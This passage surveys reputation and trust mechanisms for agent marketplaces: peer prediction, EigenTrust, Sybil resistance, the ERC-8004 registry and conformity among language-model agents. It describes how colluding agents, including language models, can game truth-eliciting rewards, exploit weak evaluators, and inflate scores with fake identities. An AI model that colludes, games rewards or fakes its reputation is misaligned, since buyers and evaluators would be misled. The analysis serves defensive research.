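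According to *How to Use Information Theory to Mitigate Unfair Rating Attacks*, blocking suspicious Witnesses can only reduce robustness, unless the Buyer can use only a limited number of ratings. This challenges the practice of filtering out suspicious reports, although a Buyer that can't interpret such a report correctly may still be better off without it. The same paper finds that observing transactions increases robustness. *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity* finds that attacks harm the Buyer more when honest ratings are subjective.

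### A game in which agents rate each other's honesty

Yu and Singh's method and TRAVOS both need deliveries to check reports against. In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022) studied agents that have almost nothing to check reports against. The agents talk in pairs, and they only discuss how honest a particular agent is, who may be one of the two speakers. Each agent stores its belief about every agent's honesty, including its own, as a Beta distribution. An agent's reputation is the average honesty that the others attribute to it, and its self-esteem is the honesty it attributes to itself.

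An ordinary agent tells the truth with a fixed probability. When it lies, it starts from what it thinks the listener believes, then raises that value for agents that have spoken well of it and lowers it for those that have not. Each lie has a 10% chance of being detected. Listeners also become suspicious when a statement differs greatly from their own beliefs.

The main experiment had three agents, called black, cyan and red. Black told the truth 97% of the time and cyan 80%. Red was truthful 14% of the time when it played as an ordinary agent, and never when it used one of five deceptive strategies:

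- Deceptive: lie in every statement.
- Clever: also model what the others believe, to detect lies and construct better ones.
- Manipulative: be clever, flatter the listener and seek out agents with low reputations.
- Dominant: be clever, talk mostly about itself and seek out agents with high reputations.
- Destructive: be clever, attack its enemies in front of agents with high reputations and never give a lie away.

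Enßlin and colleagues ran each setup 100 times. The table shows red's results.

| Red's strategy | Average reputation | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Deceptive | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Clever | 0.40 | 0.30 near the end |
| Manipulative | Highest of all | Highest of all |
| Dominant | About 0.40 | Higher than clever |
| Destructive | 0.45 | Most often below 0.05, but rising |

The dominant strategy was the riskiest. It gave red a reputation above 0.95 about ten times as often as the clever strategy and twice as often as the manipulative one, but red's average reputation was no higher than with the clever strategy. In larger groups of four or five agents, all three specialised strategies still worked, but red gained less from them, and the destructive strategy produced the highest average reputation.

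Red's self-esteem rose even though it recorded every lie it told, because it also updated its view of itself from what the others said, and they were repeating its lies. The dominant agent talked about itself most, so its self-esteem closely followed its reputation. The destructive agent rarely talked about itself and kept a more accurate view of itself. An agent that learns its own reliability from others in this way may report too much confidence without lying.

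Red's strategies also affected the other agents. When red was manipulative, its flattery raised black's and cyan's self-esteem above their true honesty. When red was destructive, both often ended up with almost no reputation. Even when red was ordinary, black had an average reputation of only about 0.65, with results clustered around 0.93 and 0.33. Because black nearly always said what it believed, it contradicted the others more often, and they sometimes took this for lying.

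Repeated propaganda could also disable the agents' lie detection. In a separate simulation, red kept claiming to be almost perfectly honest. Two of the three listeners trusted it less at first. But they judged each statement against the median surprise of their last ten messages, and after five rounds red's extreme claims had raised that median. Red's reputation with them then grew, most with the listener that had been most sceptical, before eventually collapsing again. A listener that also modelled red's beliefs and likely lies resisted the propaganda better and persuaded the others to distrust red.

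Enßlin and colleagues describe the strategies as ad hoc choices inspired by human personality types, and in the main experiment they always kept the agents black and cyan mostly honest. The rankings may therefore not hold in a market.

### Paying Witnesses to tell the truth

A marketplace can also pay Witnesses in a way that makes honesty profitable, even if it never learns whether their reports are true. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes the peer-prediction method, which pays each rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's report.

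Suppose half of all Sellers are good and deliver good batches 90% of the time, while the other half are bad and do so 30% of the time. The operator knows these figures but not whether Seller 1 is good or bad. Witness 1 and Witness 2 each receive one batch from Seller 1.

1. If Witness 1 received a good batch, the probability that Seller 1 is good rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The probability that Witness 2 also received a good batch is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.
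2. If Witness 1 received a bad batch, the same calculation gives 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.3 = 0.375.
3. Witness 1 only has to report "good" or "bad". The operator turns the report into a forecast of 0.75 or 0.375 that Witness 2 will report "good".
4. The operator pays Witness 1 an amount equal to 1 minus the forecast's Brier score, with Witness 2's report as the outcome.

If Witness 2 is honest, Witness 1 can expect the following payments:

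| Batch received | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Bad | 0.63 | 0.77 |

An agent that lies loses 0.14 in either case. If a Seller offers a bribe of 5 for a false "good", the operator has to multiply the payments by at least 36 so that honesty pays more than lying. Higher payments can also reward effort. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) mention workers paid per task, who can earn more by rushing. They also describe a diner who hides a good opinion of a restaurant so that it won't get crowded.

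Honesty is one of several Nash equilibria in this scheme, which means that no Witness gains by lying if the others are honest. If both Witnesses always report "good", whatever they received, each gets 0.94, while honest Witnesses average 0.79. A Witness that switched to "bad" would get only 0.61. Always reporting "bad" is also an equilibrium and gives each Witness 0.86. The two Witnesses can therefore get more than they would by being honest if they agree to always give the same report, which gives the operator no information about what they received.

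A comment on the blog post *pluralistic ignorance and bayesian truth serum* (2010) argues that whenever a scheme scores participants only against each other's reports, nobody has a reason to abandon a false answer that everyone else is expected to give. An operator can break such an agreement by occasionally inspecting a batch itself, because the Witnesses then have its findings to predict as well as each other's reports.

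### Rewards that don't favour agreement

Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) asks participants for their own answers and for predictions of how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If the group predicted that 20% of Witnesses would call a batch defective and 30% do, "defective" scores well although most Witnesses disagree. Prelec shows that truthful answers maximise the expected score even for people who believe they are in the minority. The method works only with enough participants, a limit that later work by Witkowski and Parkes tries to overcome.

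Another approach compares two agents' answers over many questions. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies it to language models, using a reward based on a determinant. For yes-or-no answers, the determinant is

(share both "yes" × share both "no") − (share only the first "yes" × share only the second "yes")

If the two Witnesses in the example report honestly on many Sellers, both say "good" 45% of the time, both say "bad" 25% of the time, and each says "good" while the other says "bad" 15% of the time. The determinant is 0.45 × 0.25 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.09. If one Witness always says "good", the determinant is zero, so the Witnesses get no reward for uninformative agreement. If one reverses its true answer 20% of the time, the determinant falls to 0.054.

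The paper proves that truth-telling is a dominant strategy under this reward, meaning it is a best choice whatever the other agents do. But an agent can earn the same reward by consistently swapping its answers, saying "good" for every bad batch and "bad" for every good one, because the reward depends on the square of the determinant, which is the same either way. An operator needs a few cases with known answers to tell truthful answers from swapped ones.

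The proof assumes that an agent's report depends only on its own answer to the question. Colluding agents can break this assumption by basing their reports on something else they both see. If both Witnesses say "good" whenever the order number is even and "bad" whenever it is odd, they agree every time and the determinant is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, well above the 0.09 for honest reports. Language models with similar training might cause a milder form of this problem without colluding, because they could earn rewards for making the same mistakes.

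*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, including models that may be able to exploit a weaker evaluator. The method relies on the idea that truthful, informative answers are more useful for predicting others' answers, and the paper reports that it resists deception. An evaluator can stop the models from exchanging messages by running them separately, which a marketplace usually can't do with its Witnesses.

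## Reputation scores for a whole network

So far, the Buyer has kept its own trust value for each Seller and weighed each Witness's report itself. A marketplace can spare it this work by publishing one reputation score per agent, which is most useful to a Buyer that knows no Witnesses. But every Buyer then sees the same score, even if nearby and distant Buyers receive different quality from a Seller, as in Huynh's simulated market. Buyers also can't tell from the score how many ratings it is based on, who gave them or which goods they were about.

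*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for agents that hand tasks to one another, distinguishes reputation from trust. Reputation is an agent's public, verifiable history, while trust is a private threshold that depends on the context. An agent with a high reputation can therefore still fall short of the threshold another agent sets for a risky task.

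### How EigenTrust computes a score

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a public score for file-sharing networks. Users' computers, called peers, download files directly from each other in these networks, and some peers supply fakes. EigenTrust gives more weight to ratings from peers with high scores, on the assumption that a peer that supplies good files is also likely to rate others honestly. It works as follows:

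1. Each peer i subtracts its unsatisfactory downloads from peer j from its satisfactory ones. The result is its local rating of j.
2. It replaces negative ratings with zero and divides each rating by the sum of all its ratings. Its normalised trust values then add up to 1, so a malicious peer can't gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.
3. The new score of peer j is the sum, over all peers i, of i's current score times i's normalised trust in j.
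4. The network repeats step 3 until the scores stop changing.

Take three peers with these normalised trust values:

| | Trust in peer 1 | Trust in peer 2 | Trust in peer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Peer 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Peer 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If all three start with a score of 1/3, peer 1's next score is 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.50. The scores then develop like this:

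| | Peer 1 | Peer 2 | Peer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one step | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| After two steps | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The limit is the principal eigenvector of the trust matrix, which gives the algorithm its name. Each peer's score is also the share of time a visitor would spend there if it kept moving from peer to peer with probabilities equal to the trust values. In a simulation with 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten steps.

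Normalising discards information. Peer 2 gives all its trust to peer 1, its only partner with a positive rating. It would do so whether that rating was 10 (ten good downloads and no bad ones) or 1 (six good and five bad). Peer 1's score would be 0.44 in both cases, so the score doesn't show whether peer 1 was good or merely tolerable. A peer also gives zero trust both to peers that sent it mostly fakes and to peers it has never dealt with.

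The scores are also relative. They add up to 1, so the average is 0.33 among three peers and 0.001 among a thousand. A Buyer can use them to rank Sellers, but it can't compare them with the threshold L / (G + L), because that threshold applies to a probability.

### The share for pre-trusted peers

A group of peers that rate only each other can absorb the whole network's score. Suppose peers 4 and 5 join the example and give all their trust to each other. Peer 3 once got a good file from peer 4, so it now gives 0.2 of its trust to peer 4 and 0.4 each to peers 1 and 2. At every step, some of the score flows to the pair and none comes back, until the pair has all of it.

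Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by reserving a share a of the score for *pre-trusted* peers, such as computers run by the network's designers:

new score of j = (1 − a) × (sum from step 3) + a × p_j

p_j is peer j's portion of the reserved share, and the portions add up to 1. With a = 0.2 and peer 1 as the only pre-trusted peer, peers 4 and 5 end up with just 0.14 between them.

The scores depend heavily on which peers are pre-trusted. In the original network of three, making peer 3 the only pre-trusted peer changes the scores to 0.37, 0.29 and 0.35. Peer 3 moves from last place to second, although no peer's experience has changed. If peer 4 were the pre-trusted peer in the five-peer network, the malicious pair would again end up with the entire score. Kamvar and colleagues warn that no pre-trusted peer should belong to a malicious group, but leave open how to choose them. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness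 in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) criticises EigenTrust's reliance on pre-trusted peers. In a market where competing companies own the agents, it may be hard to find any that everyone accepts as neutral.

### Experiments with malicious groups

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated networks with 50 to 60 ordinary good peers and three pre-trusted ones. Good peers supplied a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. Peers picked sources at random, with probability proportional to their scores, but reserved a 10% chance for sources with a score of zero so that newcomers could earn a score. When peers always picked the source with the highest score, one peer supplied almost everything it could.

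In the first group attack, malicious peers supplied only fake files and rated only each other. When they made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Without pre-trusted peers, forming such a group greatly increased its members' scores.

Malicious peers did more damage when they also supplied some genuine files. In a network of 73 peers, 20 malicious peers had the most effect when half of their files were genuine. At that level, 28% of all downloads were fake.

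In the most efficient attack, "spies" supplied only genuine files and gave all their trust to partners that supplied only fakes. With 500 genuine uploads, this team got about 5,000 fakes downloaded, twice as many as the mixed strategy did for the same effort. The spies exploited EigenTrust's central assumption that a good supplier is also a good judge of others. A system that kept functional and referral trust separate could give the spies' judgments less weight while still recognizing that their files were good.

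These results assume that the network computes the scores correctly. In practice, EigenTrust has several peers compute each score and settles disagreements by majority vote, so a malicious group with more than 40% of the peers could influence the scores directly. Kamvar and colleagues consider a group that large unlikely unless one party creates it.

### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one party controls many identities that look independent. It can use them to praise its own Seller, blame a rival or outvote honest agents. In whitewashing, a party also takes advantage of the fact that identities are easy to create, but uses them one after another.

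An attacker can also target the 10% of downloads that EigenTrust reserves for unknown peers by running thousands of new peers, each of which supplies one fake file and disappears. Honest newcomers are so outnumbered that hardly anyone picks them. Kamvar and colleagues suggest requiring each new peer to solve a puzzle that a computer can't. That might suit people sharing files, but in a market of software agents it would exclude the honest agents too, unless their owners solved the puzzles for them.

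Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the agents doesn't change their reputations. An agent's score then depends only on its position in the network of ratings. A copying argument shows why this is fatal:

1. Suppose Seller 2 has a lower score than Seller 1.
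2. Seller 2 creates a fake copy of every agent in the network, and has the copies rate each other exactly as the originals do. One of them is a copy of Seller 1.
3. The original network and its copy now have the same structure, so a symmetric function must give Seller 1 and its copy the same score.
4. Seller 2 therefore controls an identity that ranks level with Seller 1, without a single new rating from an honest agent.

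The only symmetric functions that escape this argument give every agent the same score, which makes them useless.

Starting from a chosen trusted node breaks the symmetry, because the fake network has no link to that node. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which functions of this kind, based on paths or flows through the network, resist Sybil attacks. One example scores an agent by its best path from the trusted node, multiplying the trust values along the way. If the node trusts a Witness at 0.8 and the Witness trusts Seller 2 at 0.5, Seller 2 scores 0.4. Fake identities don't help it:

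1. Every path from the trusted node to a fake identity must first pass through an honest agent's rating of one of Seller 2's identities.
2. Each further link multiplies the value by at most 1, so no fake identity can score above 0.4.
3. Seller 2 also can't pull down a rival with a higher score. The rival's best path can't run through Seller 2, since it would then be worth at most 0.4.

Maximum flow is another example. Each rating has a capacity, like a pipe, and an agent's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the trusted node. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) illustrates this with an attacker that controls four identities. Honest agents have only two links to them, each with a capacity of 10.

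1. Everything that flows from the honest agents to the attacker must cross these two links.
2. The total flow is therefore at most 20.
3. The attacker can add identities or raise the capacities between them to 1,000, but neither changes the two links, so the limit stays at 20.

Under maximum flow, a Seller can overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score. Suppose the trusted node gives Seller 1 a capacity of 5 and Seller 2 a capacity of 3, and Seller 1 gives Seller 2 another 5. Seller 2 scores 8 and Seller 1 scores 5. If Seller 1 withdraws its rating, Seller 2 drops to 3 and falls behind. The best-path rule avoids this, but it ignores how many agents support a Seller, so a hundred independent recommendations count for no more than the best one.

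Some reputation functions can be manipulated with fake peers even when the network has a trusted node. In the five-peer example with peer 1 pre-trusted, peer 4 would score 0.032 if it were alone and rated nobody. Adding peer 5 as a fake partner raises peer 4's score to 0.079. More fakes would not raise it further, so EigenTrust limits the gain but doesn't eliminate it.

These functions also lose some of the advantages of a public score. Agents see different scores if each starts from a node it trusts, and they depend on whoever chose the starting node if they all use the same one. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that a reputation system can't be generalisable, trustless (free of any trusted party) and Sybil-resistant at the same time.

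### ERC-8004, a registry in use

Public registries for language-model agents already exist. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for registries on Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared public ledger that no single operator controls. It describes three:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and an owner, and links to a file that describes the agent's services.
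- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients, with optional links to evidence such as proof of payment.
- The validation registry stores the results of independent checks, for example by a validator that runs the job again.

According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide by the infrastructure company Alchemy, the standard was still a draft in September 2026. Its identity and reputation registries had been running on Ethereum since January and were available on more than twenty networks. The official deployment did not include the validation registry because its developers had withdrawn it for rework.

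ERC-8004 leaves most of the problems in this section to others. It sets no official score, so users have to decide which reviewers to count and how to combine their ratings. It also can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work. The first draft let clients give feedback only if the agent had authorised it. A dishonest agent could authorise its own fake clients, and a later revision, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warned that authorisation only partly limits spam. In the version finally deployed, any address can rate any agent except one that it owns or operates.

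Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
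| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Registrations have grown quickly since then, and Zhang and colleagues put the total at more than 550,000 by October. The table suggests that few of these identities are working agents.

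Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing the first payment into each reviewer's account and grouping accounts that led back to the same funder. A shared funder does not prove a Sybil attack, because independent users can get their first funds from the same exchange. However, the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent reviews.

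The lack of evidence for real dealings doesn't depend on this method. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment agents there normally use, so most of the others had probably never bought anything from the agents they rated.

The feedback would be hard to combine even if it were honest. The same field holds ratings from 0 to 5, ratings from 0 to 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. It also accepts extreme values, so a single record can distort an average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one more record of about −155,000 would bring that to zero.

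Capping values at 100 stops that attack but not a slower one. To raise an average m over n ratings to a target τ, an attacker needs

n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with five ratings that average 80 needs five more to reach 90, and the median agent in the study needed just one. A median would be harder to move than an average, but only while fake records are in the minority. At Base's prices, outnumbering 1,552 honest records would cost about $4.20. Xiong and colleagues therefore also recommend tying feedback to verified transactions and limiting the influence of each funder. They did not measure whether the manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money.

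### Proposals that go beyond a single score

AgentValve uses the flow limit to control payments by reserving capacity along the path for each one. Good or neutral feedback releases the capacity, while bad feedback uses it up permanently, so the honest agents' combined losses can't exceed the capacity they extended to the attacker. A maximum-flow score alone would not protect a Buyer that deals with many of an attacker's identities. If each of 1,000 fakes scored 20 and the Buyer risked 20 on each, it could lose 20,000.

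An attacker could instead pose as a buyer and use false complaints to destroy capacity between honest agents. But it can get capacity into the honest part of the network only by paying honest sellers. Paths also have a maximum length, and if that is four links, each dollar the attacker pays can destroy at most three dollars of capacity. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype, and losses stayed within the limit in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. The system still needs honest "TrustRoots" to supply the first capacity, and choosing them poses the same problem as in EigenTrust.

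Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose replacing the single score with a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. A card records how often the agent succeeded, how recently, and how rigorously someone checked the work. In their example, agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate confirmed by automated tests, and ten security tasks. Agent β has completed only 50 debugging tasks, with 88% success, but also 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate confirmed by experts. A single score would probably favour α for a security audit. With cards, β gets the job, because α's debugging record doesn't count and its security tasks count for little, since only automated scanners checked them.

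AgentReputation is a concept without an implementation or experiments. It ranks types of checks from weak to strong, but weighting evidence requires knowing how much stronger one check is than another. Chishti and colleagues list measuring that difference as an open problem, along with verifiers that collude with agents and the handling of newcomers.

Tomašev and colleagues' framework is also a proposal. They describe three ways to build a reputation:

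- A permanent ledger records the result of every task. An agent can inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks.
- Other agents sign credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. The reader then has to know which signers to trust, or an attacker's fake identities could certify each other.
- Behavioural scores measure how an agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning and whether it follows safety rules.

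The framework would give reputable agents more freedom and revoke an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly fell. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that clients may try to damage a competitor by falsely reporting failures. If a system based permissions on scores as easy to change as those on Base, a rival could get an honest agent's permissions revoked for less than a cent.

### When the model behind an identity changes

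Even an accurate score describes only past behaviour, and a software agent can change completely between tasks. A developer in the discussion thread for *ERC-8004* objected that an agent's signature does not include the language model it uses, although a different model can make the agent behave very differently. Singh notes that a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight.

Suppose an agent's old model delivered 95 good results out of 100, and its owner switches to a cheaper model that succeeds 60% of the time. After 20 more tasks, 12 of them good, the Beta formula gives the combined record a trust of 0.89. The new model's results alone would give 0.59. A forgetting factor would correct the score faster, but only after customers had received the bad results.

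A registry could keep a separate record for each model version and use the old score as a prior. If the old trust of 0.94 counted as ten imaginary tasks, the new version would have a score of 0.71 after the same 20 tasks. But this works only if the change shows up in the registry. An owner can leave the old model's name in the registration file, and may not know that the supplier has updated the model. Special hardware can prove which code an agent ran, and the validation registry could record such proofs once it is available. For a model that runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier would have to provide the proof.

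The owner can change as well. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, so a dishonest buyer can purchase one with a good record and inherit its reputation. If the same owner installs a new model, past results are still some evidence of the owner's honesty but little evidence of the agent's competence. If a new owner keeps the old model, the evidence of competence may still hold, but the new owner can instruct the agent to cheat.

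## How far an agent yields to the group

An agent conforms, in the strict sense, only when it moves further towards the group than the members' reliability justifies. Suppose the Buyer puts the chance that a batch is good at 0.6, and three independent Witnesses, each right 70% of the time on such questions, call the batch defective. By Bayes' rule, the Buyer's estimate should fall to 0.11. If all three are repeating the result of one test, it should fall only to 0.39. A Buyer that still drops to 0.11 has treated their agreement itself as evidence.

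*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) uses a similar distinction from social psychology. An agent under informational influence uses others' answers to settle its own uncertainty, while an agent under normative influence goes along with the group for the sake of agreeing. The change of answer can look the same in both cases.

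To separate conformity from justified trust, an experimenter can vary something unrelated to the peers' reliability. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without group labels, the models switched to it in 13.3% of trials. When the researchers assigned a model to "Group Blue", the rate was 16.4% if the peers were also Blue and 4.2% if they were Green. The colours were arbitrary, so the peers' reliability can't justify this gap. Asking the models to reason before answering narrowed the gap, to 8.0% with Blue peers and 4.8% with Green peers.

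### Averaging with fixed weights

The classical models of group influence leave out the reasons for it. In the model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each agent repeatedly replaces its view with a weighted average of everyone's views, including its own:

new view of agent i = sum over all agents j of (weight i gives to j × j's current view)

Each agent's weights, including its self-weight, add up to 1 and never change.

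The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds an attachment to the agent's first view:

new view = susceptibility × DeGroot average + (1 − susceptibility) × first view

*Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) explains that the DeGroot model is the special case in which every agent has a susceptibility of 1. An agent with a susceptibility of 0 never changes its opinion.

Suppose agents A, B and C initially estimate the chance that a batch is good as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Each gives itself a weight of 0.5 and each of the others 0.25. In the Friedkin–Johnsen rows, susceptibility is 0.5 except where C never moves.

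| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First views | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| DeGroot, after one round | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| DeGroot, in the end | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| DeGroot, C never moves, after five rounds | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| DeGroot, C never moves, in the end | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, in the end | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, C never moves, in the end | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

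If C never moves, A and B end up at C's value of 0.30 in the DeGroot model, even though each gives C a weight of only 0.25. C keeps pulling them towards 0.30, and nothing pulls them back. Cutting C's weight to 0.05 and giving the difference to the other honest agent only delays this. A and B would still be at about 0.57 after ten rounds, but they would eventually reach 0.30. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, their attachment to their first views keeps them from moving all the way to 0.30.

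*Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) gives the general condition for consensus in the DeGroot model. After some number of rounds, at least one agent's initial view must contribute to every agent's current view. C's initial view meets this condition. If A also refused to move from 0.90, no agent's initial view would meet it, and B would stay at 0.60, between A and C.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested the DeGroot model with twenty agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, and a separate model scored their messages on a scale from "against" to "for". In the main experiments, prompts told the agents how much weight to give their own previous opinion.

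The agents usually came close to agreement, and at about the speed the model predicts:

rounds needed to halve the disagreement = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix in absolute size, and it tends to be smaller in better-connected networks. But the model failed to predict what the agents would agree on. It got the final position (for, neutral or against) right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups drifted against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side.

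The Friedkin–Johnsen formula can represent a language model's existing preference if the opinion the model already favours replaces each agent's initial opinion. If the favoured opinion gets a weight of 10% in each round, the gap between it and the group's average shrinks by 88% within 20 rounds. The effect is like that of an agent that never changes its opinion, except that no agent in the network stands out as stubborn.

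### Pooling answers by confidence

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, use a rule that also takes account of how sure each agent is. Agents judge whether a claim is true (0) or false (1) and state their confidence. With s for the self-weight, each agent then computes

score = [s × own confidence × own answer + (1 − s) × sum of (neighbour's confidence × neighbour's answer)] / [s × own confidence + (1 − s) × sum of neighbours' confidence]

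It answers "false" if the score is at least 0.5 and "true" otherwise.

Suppose an agent answers "false" with confidence 0.6, and three neighbours answer "true" with confidence 0.9 each. With a self-weight of 0.75, the score is

0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 2.7) = 0.45 / 1.125 = 0.40

and the agent switches. With a self-weight of 0.9, the score is 0.54 / 0.81 = 0.67 and it holds.

The agent's self-weight in this rule therefore differs from its actual share of influence, which was 0.40 in the first case. The rule adds up the neighbours' confidence instead of averaging it, so each extra neighbour reduces the agent's share. The agent needs a self-weight of at least 0.82 to keep its position against three such neighbours, and at least 0.90 against six. The rule also uses stated confidence without adjusting it, although language models are often poorly calibrated.

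Han and colleagues tested the rule with groups of seven agents on 448 claims that editors of the fact-checking site Snopes had assessed. They chose older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) because their training ended before the claims appeared. In a star network, six agents reported once to a seventh, the hub, which decided. In other networks, agents exchanged answers with two to six neighbours for up to ten rounds.

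| Self-weight | GPT-4o hub in a star: accuracy | Six GPT-4o agents reporting to it: accuracy | Seven GPT-4o agents, all connected: accuracy | Rounds to consensus, all connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 5.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 2.9 |

A self-weight of 0.75 was most often best across the paper's measures, and it gave the most accurate group decisions with every model and network. Accuracy fell when self-weight rose from 0.75 to 1 for all three models, in both the star and a three-level hierarchy, which contradicts the paper's statement that the hub's accuracy rises steadily with self-weight.

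A more serious doubt is that something other than the self-weight may have caused much of the hub's improvement. The third column shows that the six reporting agents' accuracy also rose, by 12 points between self-weights of 0 and 0.75, almost as much as the hub's. These agents answered before any pooling, without seeing anyone else's answer, so the hub's self-weight should not have affected them. The paper gives standard errors only as "below 0.09", which is too loose to rule out chance in any single comparison.

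Surprisingly, the agents reached consensus fastest in the last column, where the self-weight is 1 and the rule gives neighbours' answers no weight. They could still influence each other because every prompt in the later rounds included the neighbours' answers and reasons, so setting the self-weight to 1 does not prevent conformity.

### Cascades into confident error

In a cascade, agents adopt an answer because others have adopted it, and each agent that switches makes the answer look better supported. Suppose that four of seven connected agents give the right answer with confidence 0.5, and three give the wrong answer with confidence 0.9. With a self-weight of 0.5, the right answer has 2.0 of the total confidence of 4.7, a share of 0.43, so all four switch to the wrong answer. If agents then raise their confidence because everyone agrees, the group ends up unanimous and more confident than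 before.

With a self-weight of 0.75, each of the four correct agents calculates a share of 0.53 for its own answer and keeps that answer. The three wrong agents also keep theirs, so the group doesn't reach consensus, but a majority vote still gives the right answer.

Han and colleagues report a cascade among seven agents judging the claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. At first, four of the agents correctly called it false, with an average confidence of 0.61. By the third round, all seven called it true, with an average confidence of 0.75.

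The pooling formula can't explain how this cascade began. Applied to the first answers, it would have left the four correct agents' answers unchanged at any self-weight, and at a self-weight of 0.5 it would have switched the other three to the correct answer. The agents must have changed their answers after reading each other's reasons, in particular the suggestion that spiders run to the nearest cover, which may be a person. By the end, one agent gave "network agreement" as its justification.

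### Measuring conformity in language models

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, an early benchmark for conformity. It has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, which a model first answers alone. The model then answers after six simulated agents in four situations:

- Correct guidance: the others give the right answer.
- Wrong guidance: they all give the same wrong answer.
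- Trust: they were right in earlier rounds but are wrong now.
- Doubt: they were wrong in earlier rounds but are right now.

In the last three, the conformity rate is the share of questions a model answered correctly alone that it got wrong in the group. It averaged 23.5% under wrong guidance, 31.3% under trust and 47.2% under doubt across the largest models from five series. Individual models differed widely under wrong guidance, with a rate of 95% for Qwen2-7B and 10% for Llama 3.1 405B.

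These rates combine different kinds of behaviour. In the doubt situation, a model that gives up a right answer moves away from the group, which is the opposite of conformity. In the trust situation, following agents that have been right every time may be sensible. Only wrong guidance comes close to testing strict conformity, and even there the model has no reason to think that six agreeing agents are unreliable.

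BenchForm also doesn't show how many answers would have changed anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five GPT-4o agents. When the agents disagreed on a question, the researchers asked each one to answer again under three separate conditions: after reflecting alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning. They counted each agent's response to each question as one case.

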